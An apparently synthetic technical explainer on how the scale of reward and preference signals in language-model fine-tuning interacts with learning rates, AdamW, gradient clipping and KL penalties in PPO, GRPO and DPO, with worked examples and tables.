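# Scaling reward and preference signals when fine-tuning language models, and how scale interacts with learning rates and clipping

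## From a preference to a change in the model's weights

Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters (or weights) of a language model that already predicts text well, so that it gives better answers. The parameters are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. People compare answers to judge which are better, or a program marks them right or wrong. Training turns each judgement into a number and multiplies that number by a gradient, which is the direction in which the parameters would have to change to make the judged answer more probable. Other things equal, a larger number changes the parameters more.

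The size of that number is partly arbitrary because it depends on how the scores were produced, so practitioners rescale it. They subtract averages, divide by standard deviations or set a coefficient by hand. How much rescaling matters depends on the learning rate, which multiplies every update; the optimiser, which converts gradients into updates; and clipping, a name for several different limits on extreme values.

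Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trying things and receiving rewards. The language model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters.

### Comparisons and scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a typical way of collecting preferences. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer they had replaced so that it outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.

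The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired contests:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

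Only the gap enters the formula, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Add any amount $f(x)$ to the scores of all answers to a prompt, and it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{r_1+f}}{e^{r_1+f}+e^{r_2+f}}=\frac{e^{f}\,e^{r_1}}{e^{f}\,(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})}=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state a version of this as a lemma in which $f$ can be a different number for every prompt. A poem that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a proof that scores 1. The InstructGPT team noted that their loss was "invariant to shifts in reward" and added a bias that gave the labellers' own demonstrations a mean score of 0 before reinforcement learning began. But a single bias shifts the scores for all prompts equally, so the offsets between prompts remain whatever the reward model's training happened to produce. A single score is also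 not a probability that the answer is good, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration layer for anyone who wants to use it as one.

Preference data don't determine the unit of the reward scores. Suppose that a labeller perceives the quality of each answer with some random error and picks whichever looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with a spread of 1, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows this by deriving the formula as a special case of a model with noisy scores. If the spread is $T$ instead, the probability of choosing the first answer becomes $\sigma((r_1-r_2)/T)$, so multiplying all scores and $T$ by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients*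 (2026) makes this point about reward weights and the "temperature" of choices. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* makes it about logit models in general, which include Bradley-Terry. The data identify only the product of the scale and the coefficients, so analysts commonly set the scale to 1.

Reward models follow that convention, so one point of score corresponds to a certain amount of labeller noise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a worked example. Doubling $T$ has the same effect as halving every difference in quality, so labellers who ordered a pair correctly 90% of the time would do so only 75% of the time. If researchers fit a reward model with $T=1$ to both sets of labels, it will learn a gap of about 2.2 from the cleaner set and 1.1 from the noisier one, for the same two answers. Real labels are noisy enough for this to matter.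 The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The loss on a pair keeps falling however wide the gap grows, so if the comparisons never contradict each other, the final spread of the scores also depends on when training stops.

### Learned and verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can judge the response. It compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the tests for a piece of code, and returns a verifiable reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek on training models for mathematics, distinguishes two sources of reward: "Rule", which judges a response by the correctness of its answer, and "Model", which scores it with a trained reward model. DeepSeek trained its reward model on judgements from the rule, so the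 two sources are not fully separate, and a learned reward need not come from human preferences.

Results obtained with verifiable rewards may not carry over to learned reward scores, or the reverse, partly for arithmetical reasons. A verifiable reward of 0 or 1 means the same thing on every prompt, whereas learned scores have the arbitrary zero and noise-dependent unit of the Bradley-Terry model. Verifiable rewards also tie often; for example, if every answer to a hard problem is wrong, every reward is 0. Learned scores are real numbers and almost never tie, so even equally good answers get slightly different scores, and the differences may only be the reward model's error. A method that magnifies small differences can therefore behave quite differently with the two kinds of reward.

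The other part concerns what happens as the policy changes. A learned reward model is accurate on answers like those in its training data. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a reason for the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy, and describes retraining it on fresh samples mixed with 10% of the earlier data. An automatic check applies the same test however far the policy has moved, although it can pass a correct answer reached by wrong reasoning. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that many people who train on verifiable rewards turn the KL penalty off. So a scaling rule or learning rate that moves the policy quickly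 may work well with an automatic check but do harm with a reward model, whose scores can keep rising after the answers stop improving.

### Sampled answers, baseline and advantage

Training then repeats three steps: the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model or checker scores them, and the optimiser changes the parameters a little. For example, the policy might produce eight answers to a maths problem, one of them correct. With a verifiable reward, the correct answer receives 1 and the other seven receive 0. A set of answers to one prompt from the same training step is called a *group*.

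The policy gradient converts these numbers into a direction for the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and sampled answers, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that most increases the log-probability of answer $y$. The multiplier $A$ is the *advantage*, or how much better the answer did than some baseline. The update makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. An answer is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The same $A$ multiplies every token's term unless the method estimates advantages token by token.

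The formula would also work, on average, with the raw reward in place of the advantage. To see the trouble with that, add 5 to all eight rewards, a shift that the Bradley-Terry loss would never register. The rewards are now 6 and 5, and the update makes every answer more probable, right or wrong. Over infinitely many samples the extra pushes cancel, since the probabilities of all answers must sum to 1:

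$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

They do not cancel over eight samples, and the remainder is noise. By the same identity, subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ that does not depend on the answer does not change the expected gradient, and it can remove much of the noise.

The simplest baseline for a group is its mean reward, here $1/8=0.125$. The correct answer then has an advantage of $1-0.125=0.875$, and each wrong answer has $0-0.125=-0.125$. The eight advantages sum to zero. Adding 5 to every reward raises the mean to 5.125 and leaves the advantages unchanged, so subtracting the group's mean removes the effect of the arbitrary zero point, even if that point differs between prompts. Subtracting the mean over a whole batch of different prompts would remove only the average offset. If all eight answers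 had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the group would be a *silent group*, meaning that it contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

The group's mean includes the reward of the answer being evaluated, so it depends on that answer. The leave-one-out baseline avoids this by averaging the other seven rewards, which gives the correct answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer about −0.143. Lambert shows that these are the mean-centred values multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of answers in the group, which is 8/7 here. The two baselines therefore give the same gradient direction and differ only in scale.

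### The objectives of PPO, GRPO and DPO

Generating answers is expensive, and it is tempting to take several optimisation steps on each batch. But after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that repeated steps on the plain policy gradient often lead to "destructively large policy updates". Their method, PPO, maximises a clipped objective instead:

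$$J_{\text{PPO}}=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The index $t$ runs over tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $A_t$ is that token's advantage. The importance ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the answer. The function $\operatorname{clip}$ keeps the ratio within a band around 1, and $\varepsilon$ sets the band's width. Schulman and colleagues suggest $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

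With that value, a token in the correct answer of the example stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token in a wrong answer stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. The minimum makes the rule one-sided, so a token whose probability has moved the wrong way keeps its full gradient, however far it has moved. On the first step after sampling, every ratio equals 1, so the clip does nothing and PPO coincides with the policy gradient. In *Lecture 4* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert points out that the clip never triggers if each batch is left undivided and used for a single step.

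In its usual form PPO obtains its baseline from a value function, a second trained model that predicts, at each token, the reward still to come. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a method that does without one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes the advantage from the group alone:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\operatorname{std}$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by it makes advantages larger in groups whose rewards vary little. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation is called *standardisation*, or whitening. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same $A_i$, puts it into PPO's clipped expression, and averages the result over the tokens of each answer and then over the group. DeepSeek first ran GRPO with a learned reward model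 and 64 answers per question.

PPO and GRPO also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. Fine-tuning with PPO normally subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO subtracts the penalty from the objective as a separate term. Any centring or division applied to the reward also applies to a penalty inside it, while a separate term keeps its size when the advantages grow or shrink.

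Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, dispenses with the reward model and with sampling during training. They start from a known result: the policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, far too many to compute. It depends on the prompt alone, however, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is a shift of the kind that the Bradley-Terry formula ignores. What remains after substitution is a loss on the policy itself:

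$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big],\qquad \Delta=h(y_w)-h(y_l)$$

Here $h(y)$ is the log-probability of answer $y$ under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and the average is over a fixed set of comparisons. The *margin* $\Delta$ is how much more, in log-probability, the policy favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. The constant $\beta$ converts that margin into the units of a Bradley-Terry score, so it plays the same role as $1/T$ in the model of the noisy labeller.

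### Four kinds of clipping

Besides PPO's rule for the importance ratio, three other operations are called clipping, and they act at different points between the reward and the update. In the table, $c$ is a limit the practitioner chooses, $g$ is the gradient of the loss over a whole batch, and $\lVert g\rVert$ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Quantity with a limit | Rule | Effect beyond the limit |
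|---|---|---|
| Reward | $r\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}(r,-c,c)$ | The limit replaces the score before the baseline enters |
| Advantage | $A\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}(A,-c,c)$ | The answer pushes in the same direction with a smaller multiplier |
| Importance ratio | PPO's minimum | The token's gradient vanishes if the ratio has moved in the favoured direction |
| Gradient norm | $g\leftarrow g\cdot\min(1,\,c/\lVert g\rVert)$ | The whole gradient shrinks and keeps its direction |

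In the example with eight answers, it matters whether clipping comes before or after subtracting the mean. Clipping the rewards at 0.5 lowers the correct answer's reward to 0.5 and the mean to 0.0625, so the advantages become 0.4375 for the correct answer and −0.0625 for each wrong one. All of them have halved, and they still sum to zero. Clipping the advantages at 0.5 instead lowers the correct answer's advantage from 0.875 to 0.5 but leaves the seven wrong answers at −0.125 each. The advantages then sum to −0.375, so the wrong answers are discouraged more in total than the correct one is encouraged.

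Gradient-norm clipping rescales the whole batch's gradient, so a single answer with an extreme advantage can make the gradient so large that clipping shrinks every other answer's contribution too. Lambert notes that many PPO implementations also clip the value function's predictions, but this constrains the training of the baseline and affects the policy only indirectly.

### The optimiser's step

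The last stage applies the gradient to the parameters. Optimisers minimise, so for PPO and GRPO the loss is the objective with its sign reversed. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the plainest rule:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,g$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The standard choice for language models is AdamW, from Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it in one line:

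$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\delta}-\eta\lambda\theta$$

All operations act on each parameter separately. The symbol $\hat m$ is a running average of recent gradients and $\hat v$ a running average of their squares, both corrected for having started at zero. By default, each new gradient enters $\hat m$ with weight 10% and its square enters $\hat v$ with weight 0.1%, so $\hat v$ averages over many more steps. The constant $\delta$, by default $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. Since the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to the gradient, multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves their ratio nearly unchanged.

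The final term is weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero at a rate $\lambda$. Loshchilov and Hutter moved it outside the fraction because parameters with a history of large gradients would otherwise decay less than the others. In their algorithm, the base learning rate multiplies only the fraction, and a schedule multiplies both terms. In the one-line form above, $\eta$ multiplies both, so raising the learning rate also strengthens the decay. Both $\hat m$ and the decay term can be nonzero when the current gradient is zero, so a batch made up entirely of silent groups can still move the parameters.

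Learning rates for this kind of training are small. Lambert lists $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ as typical for PPO on language models, and DeepSeek used $10^{-6}$ for its policy and $2\times10^{-5}$ for its reward model. The *effective step* is the change in the parameters in one update. It depends on the size of the signal, the clipping rules and the optimiser as well as the learning rate.

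## What happens when the signal is multiplied by a constant

Suppose that a practitioner multiplies every advantage in every batch by the same number $c$, for instance 10. Each term of the policy gradient contains one advantage, so the whole gradient grows from $g$ to $cg$ and keeps its direction. Under SGD the step grows by the same factor:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(c\,g)=\theta-(\eta c)\,g$$

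Ten times the advantages and ten times the learning rate therefore lead to the same parameters. Under AdamW the running average $\hat m$ becomes $c\hat m$, and $\hat v$, which averages squares, becomes $c^2\hat v$. The gradient part of the step is then

$$\eta\,\frac{c\,\hat m}{\sqrt{c^2\hat v}+\delta}=\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\delta/c}$$

If $\delta$ is negligible, $c$ cancels out. The weight-decay term $\eta\lambda\theta$ contains no gradient, so it does not change either, and the parameters update exactly as they would have without the multiplication.

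A common factor also cancels under Muon, as it does under AdamW, because Muon keeps the main directions of each weight matrix's gradient but discards their sizes. The reinforcement learning run in *INTELLECT-3* (2025) used Muon.

The cancellation applies only to a factor that all gradients share. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes forecasting models trained on several data sources, where sources with larger numerical values produced larger gradients. With SGD, some sources took about 50 times as long as others to reach a given error. Adam reduced the gap to about 10 times, but the sources still converged in order of scale. Similarly, dividing all advantages by one fixed number applies a shared factor, but GRPO divides them by each group's own standard deviation, which changes how much one prompt counts relative to another. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*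 (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO's division as a separate step size for each prompt.

### Tiny gradients and AdamW's constant

In the formula above, multiplying the signal by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\delta$ (which most papers write as $\epsilon$) by $c$. This changes the step noticeably once $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is no longer much larger than $\delta$. When $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is far smaller than $\delta$, the step is roughly $\eta\hat m/\delta$. As *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) points out, this is SGD with momentum at a learning rate of $\eta/\delta$, so the step is again proportional to $c$.

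*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, describes training on a mixture of verifiable and learned rewards. Gradients ranged from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$, and most were below $10^{-14}$. For a parameter with a steady gradient of $10^{-14}$, the default $\delta=10^{-8}$ makes the fraction in AdamW's update about one millionth instead of its normal value of 1, so the parameter barely moves. With the MiniMax team's choice of $\delta=10^{-15}$, the fraction is about 0.91. Multiplying every advantage by ten million and keeping the default $\delta$ would have had the same effect. The team found that the default settings could prevent training from converging, but they changed the averaging time of $\hat v$ as well as $\delta$, so their results don't show how much each change mattered.

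The effect can be different in smaller models. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculated $\eta/(\sqrt{v}+\delta)$ for the individual parameters of a model 50 steps into a GRPO run on code with verifiable rewards. This is the learning rate SGD would need to scale a parameter's gradient by the same amount as Adam. With $\eta=10^{-6}$, most values lay between 1 and 10, so the denominator was between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ for most parameters. A $\delta$ of $10^{-8}$ made up 1% to 10% of that, and multiplying the advantages by 10 would have lengthened these parameters' steps by about 1% to 10%. But some values reached about 100, the maximum that $\delta$ allows ($10^{-6}/10^{-8}$), so $\delta$ made up most of the denominator for those parameters.

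Results from pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of text, are mixed, which fits this account. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), lowering $\delta$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$ allowed larger early updates, and the loss fell faster. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) found no significant effect from $\delta$. $\delta$ stops mattering once it is much smaller than the gradients, but a value small enough for pretraining may not be small enough for reinforcement learning, where the gradients can differ in size.

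### Loss terms that keep their size

A practitioner who multiplies the advantages does not necessarily multiply the rest of the loss. With a separate KL penalty, as in GRPO, the gradient becomes

$$c\,g_A+\beta\,g_{\text{KL}}=c\left(g_A+\frac{\beta}{c}\,g_{\text{KL}}\right)$$

where $g_A$ comes from the advantages and $g_{\text{KL}}$ from the penalty. AdamW cancels the $c$ outside the bracket and leaves the one inside. Multiplying the advantages by 10 therefore has the same effect as cutting the KL coefficient to a tenth. If training improves afterwards, the weaker penalty may be the reason. With a penalty inside the reward, as is usual with PPO, the balance stays the same.

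An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, behaves like the separate KL penalty. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a 32-billion-parameter model to solve maths and coding problems, gives a KL coefficient of 0.001 and an entropy coefficient of 0.0001. These coefficients are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the advantages. Many recent recipes for verifiable rewards avoid the issue. The one in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, sets both coefficients to zero.

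When the policy and the value function share parameters in PPO, the optimiser receives the sum of the policy and value gradients, so a larger $c$ gives the policy loss more influence over the shared layers. With a separate value network and optimiser, $c$ does not directly affect the value function's training.

### A scale that changes during training

So far $c$ has been the same throughout training. If it changes, $\hat m$ adjusts faster than $\hat v$, because with the default decay rates of $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, $\hat m$ covers roughly the last 10 gradients and $\hat v$ roughly the last 1,000. These decay rates are unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$.

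Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out what follows. Suppose that a parameter's gradient has been steady for a long time and then changes by a factor $k$. On the $n$-th update after the change, ignoring $\delta$, the step relative to its normal size is

$$\frac{\beta_1^{\,n}+k\,(1-\beta_1^{\,n})}{\sqrt{\beta_2^{\,n}+k^2\,(1-\beta_2^{\,n})}}$$

For a tenfold rise, the numerator on the first update is $0.9+10\times0.1=1.9$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.999+100\times0.001}\approx1.05$, so the step is 1.81 times its normal size. The table gives the values for later updates, and the values for $\beta_2=0.95$, which the MiniMax team used.

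| Updates since the change | Tenfold rise, $\beta_2=0.999$ | Tenfold drop, $\beta_2=0.999$ | Tenfold rise, $\beta_2=0.95$ | Tenfold drop, $\beta_2=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 4.87 | 0.42 | 1.08 | 0.53 |
| 17 | 5.20 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 3.10 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 1.58 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the default settings, steps are largest on the 17th update after a rise, when $\hat m$ has covered most of the distance to its new value and $\hat v$ has covered less than 2%. The effects of a drop last longer. Steps shrink to about a tenth of their normal size and are still at 16% after 1,000 updates, so a run of a few hundred updates would end before they recovered. Dividing the advantages by 10 partway through a run therefore effectively cuts the learning rate, even though the same division at the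 start would have had no effect.

Noise makes the first step after a rise in the signal larger. If successive gradients are independent with a mean of zero, $\hat m$ is typically only 0.23 times $\sqrt{\hat v}$, and a tenfold rise makes the first step about four times its usual size, compared with 1.81 times without noise.

Ellis and colleagues trained agents to play video games, using a training objective that changes abruptly at known moments. They restarted Adam's step counter at each change, which reapplies the correction for averages that start at zero. On a set of Atari games, this raised the score of one algorithm, DQN, from 28.8% to 65.7% on a scale where 100% is human performance. Language models may not benefit as much, because DQN learns from its own earlier predictions in a way that GRPO does not.

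Gradual changes have a milder effect. Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why β₁ = β₂ Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, show that the step contains a term proportional to

$$(\tau_2-\tau_1)\,\frac{d\log|g|}{dt}$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two averaging times, about 10 and 1,000 updates by default. A fixed rescaling adds a constant to $\log|g|$ and leaves the term alone, while a rescaling that drifts does not. If gradients grow by 0.01% per update, steps run about 10% above normal for as long as the growth lasts. The term vanishes when $\beta_1=\beta_2$. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, studied that case in pretraining, in supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The raw averages varied in size, but the ratio that determines Adam's step had nearly the same distribution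 in all three.

### Gradient-norm clipping

Most training code clips the gradient's norm before AdamW receives it. Write $C$ for the threshold, since $c$ is now the multiplier. The optimiser gets

$$c\,g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{C}{c\,\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares this rule to a fuse that protects a circuit from an occasional surge. Whether the rule acts only occasionally depends on $c$, because practitioners set $C$ as an absolute number. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) both set $C$ to 1.0 and train on verifiable rewards using AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

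Suppose two batches have gradient norms of 0.2 and 1.0, and the clipping threshold is $C=1$. Without rescaling, neither gradient is clipped, and the second batch counts five times as much as the first. If the advantages are multiplied by 10, the norms become 2 and 10, clipping reduces both to 1, and the batches count equally. AdamW does not restore the difference, because $\hat v$ hardly changes between updates and so divides both gradients by nearly the same number. The lost difference may have been informative. For example, if most groups in the first batch had zero advantages, its few informative answers now have as much total influence as a full batch of them.

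Multiplying the advantages by 0.1 has the opposite effect. A gradient with a norm of 5, which would have been clipped, now has a norm of 0.5 and is left unchanged. Under AdamW, it is still as large relative to the gradients at neighbouring steps as before, but clipping no longer protects against it. The effect of clipping under AdamW depends on the threshold relative to the usual gradient norm, so a threshold copied from another recipe may be far too high or too low if the advantages have a different scale.

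A well-chosen clipping threshold reduces the damage from sudden rises in scale but doesn't help with drops. If $C$ is twice the usual gradient norm, clipping cuts a tenfold rise to a twofold one before it reaches AdamW. The first step is then 1.10 times normal instead of 1.81, and the largest step is about 1.9 times normal instead of 5.2.

The *INTELLECT-2* team used much lower thresholds. They trained with GRPO on verifiable rewards for maths and code, plus a reward for keeping to a target length. Gradient norms rose gradually during training, more so in larger models, and the rise often came before a collapse. The team reports that thresholds of 0.05 to 0.1 delayed the instability without slowing learning much, but did not eliminate it. The main run used 0.1. If the optimiser is AdamW, the formula suggests one reason this might help: a growing norm makes steps longer than normal, and clipping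 holds the norm constant. But once the gradient norm exceeds the threshold at every update, lowering the threshold further only multiplies all gradients by a constant, which AdamW cancels.

If clipping is active at every step, each SGD update has length $\eta C$, so increasing $c$ no longer acts like increasing the learning rate.

### Training with SGD instead of AdamW

Whether a constant factor matters therefore depends largely on the optimiser, and the case for AdamW in reinforcement learning is weaker than its popularity suggests. Mukherjee and colleagues compared it with plain SGD on three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO and always with verifiable rewards. They used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD. For maths, they trained on 35,000 problems for 270 steps, with four answers per problem. The table shows average scores over six benchmarks under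 two limits on answer length at test time.

| Model | Limit in tokens | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3K | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8K | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3K | 46.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8K | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3K | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8K | 27.6 | 29.6 |

SGD is ahead in five of the six rows, but the gaps are small, and the averages suggest a tie more than a win. Two of the benchmarks are single years of the AIME mathematics competition, with 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises the score on that benchmark by 3.3 points. The difference was larger on code, where SGD solved 8.7 percentage points more problems on the first attempt, averaged over four benchmarks. SGD finished 0.6 to 1.5 points behind in a longer run of 500 steps on puzzles that get harder as the model improves. The two optimisers also performed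 comparably under PPO.

Mukherjee and colleagues had expected a result like this from two measurements on Qwen3-1.7B. In supervised fine-tuning, AdamW's running average of past gradients pointed in almost the same direction as the current gradient, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. In reinforcement learning the similarity was −0.007, so the average did not predict the next gradient's direction. The second measurement was the standard deviation across parameters of $\sqrt{v}$, the quantity by which AdamW divides each parameter's step. It was $2.29\times10^{-7}$ in reinforcement learning and $5.11\times10^{-6}$ in supervised fine-tuning, about 22 times higher. They infer that individual step sizes matter less in reinforcement learning because the parameters need similar ones.

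The 22-fold difference between the standard deviations is weaker evidence than it seems, because a standard deviation depends on the scale of the signal. Multiplying every advantage by 22 would make the two match but would hardly change AdamW's steps. The argument depends on the spread relative to the typical value, and the learning rates calculated for individual parameters still ranged from about 0.1 to 100. The benchmark scores are better evidence that SGD is good enough.

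Those calculated rates also explain why SGD needs a learning rate 100,000 times higher than AdamW's. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ turns AdamW's nominal $10^{-6}$ into 1 to 10 for most parameters, and SGD has no such division, so its learning rate has to be comparably large from the start. The team tried SGD rates from 0.001 to 10 on Qwen3-8B, in factors of ten. Rates of 0.1 and 1 reached similar final rewards, 0.01 did worse, and training crashed at 10. Since $c$ and $\eta$ are interchangeable under SGD, apart from a small KL term in the loss, the sweep also indicates what happens when the signal's scale is wrong. At a rate of 0.1, training should go about as well with advantages ten times larger, do worse with advantages ten times smaller, and crash with advantages a hundred times larger.

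SGD also changed far fewer parameters than AdamW. In Qwen3-8B, about 0.01% of them moved by more than $10^{-5}$ over the maths run, against about 9% with AdamW. The researchers suggest that AdamW's division enlarges small updates that would otherwise be lost to rounding. If so, the scale of the signal under SGD affects both how many parameters move and how far.

These results come mostly from GRPO, which divides by each group's standard deviation and so keeps advantages at a similar size whatever the unit of the reward. That may be why one SGD learning rate worked for maths, code and puzzles. Without this division, advantages from a learned reward may not stay at a similar size. Noisier labels alone can halve the gaps between scores, and a new reward model can change them by more. Each such change alters the effective learning rate under SGD, while under AdamW it mainly alters the strength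 of the KL penalty and the number of updates that exceed the clipping threshold.

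## Rescaling and clipping rewards in PPO

In PPO, the KL penalty and the reward model's score are added together before any advantage is computed, so the unit of the score determines how strong the penalty is. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, implementations usually give the score to the last token and spread the penalty over all the tokens. Token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens and score $R$ then receives

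$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}R & \text{if } t=T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a study of the code OpenAI released with a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, gives an example with three tokens. Training has changed their log-probabilities by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64 relative to the reference model, and the answer scores 0.4. With $\beta=0.15$, the initial coefficient in OpenAI's runs, the token rewards are about 0.05, 0.006 and 0.30.

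### Dividing the score strengthens the KL penalty

Write $K$ for the sum of the log-ratios over an answer, so that its total reward is $R-\beta K$. Suppose that a practitioner divides the score by 4 and keeps $\beta=0.05$:

$$\frac{R}{4}-0.05\,K=\frac14\,\big(R-0.2\,K\big)$$

Dividing only the score $R$ by $\sigma$ has the same effect on the balance between score and penalty as multiplying the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by $\sigma$. For example, with $\beta = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 4$, the reward becomes $R/4 - 0.05K = (R - 0.2K)/4$, so the policy faces the penalty that a coefficient of 0.2 would have imposed on the original scores. The overall factor of ¼ matters little, since AdamW nearly cancels it and standardising the advantages removes it from the policy loss. Dividing both the score and the penalty by 4 gives $(R - 0.05K)/4$, which preserves their original balance.

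The table applies this to scores that initially have a standard deviation of 4, with $\beta=0.05$.

| Operation | What it changes | KL coefficient on the original scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.05 |
| Normalising once before training | The score | 0.2 throughout |
| Whitening token rewards in each batch | Score and penalty together | 0.05 |
| Dividing by a running spread that falls from 4 to 2 | The score | 0.2, falling to 0.1 |
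| Capping scores without dividing them | Scores beyond the cap | 0.05, but gains beyond the cap count for nothing |

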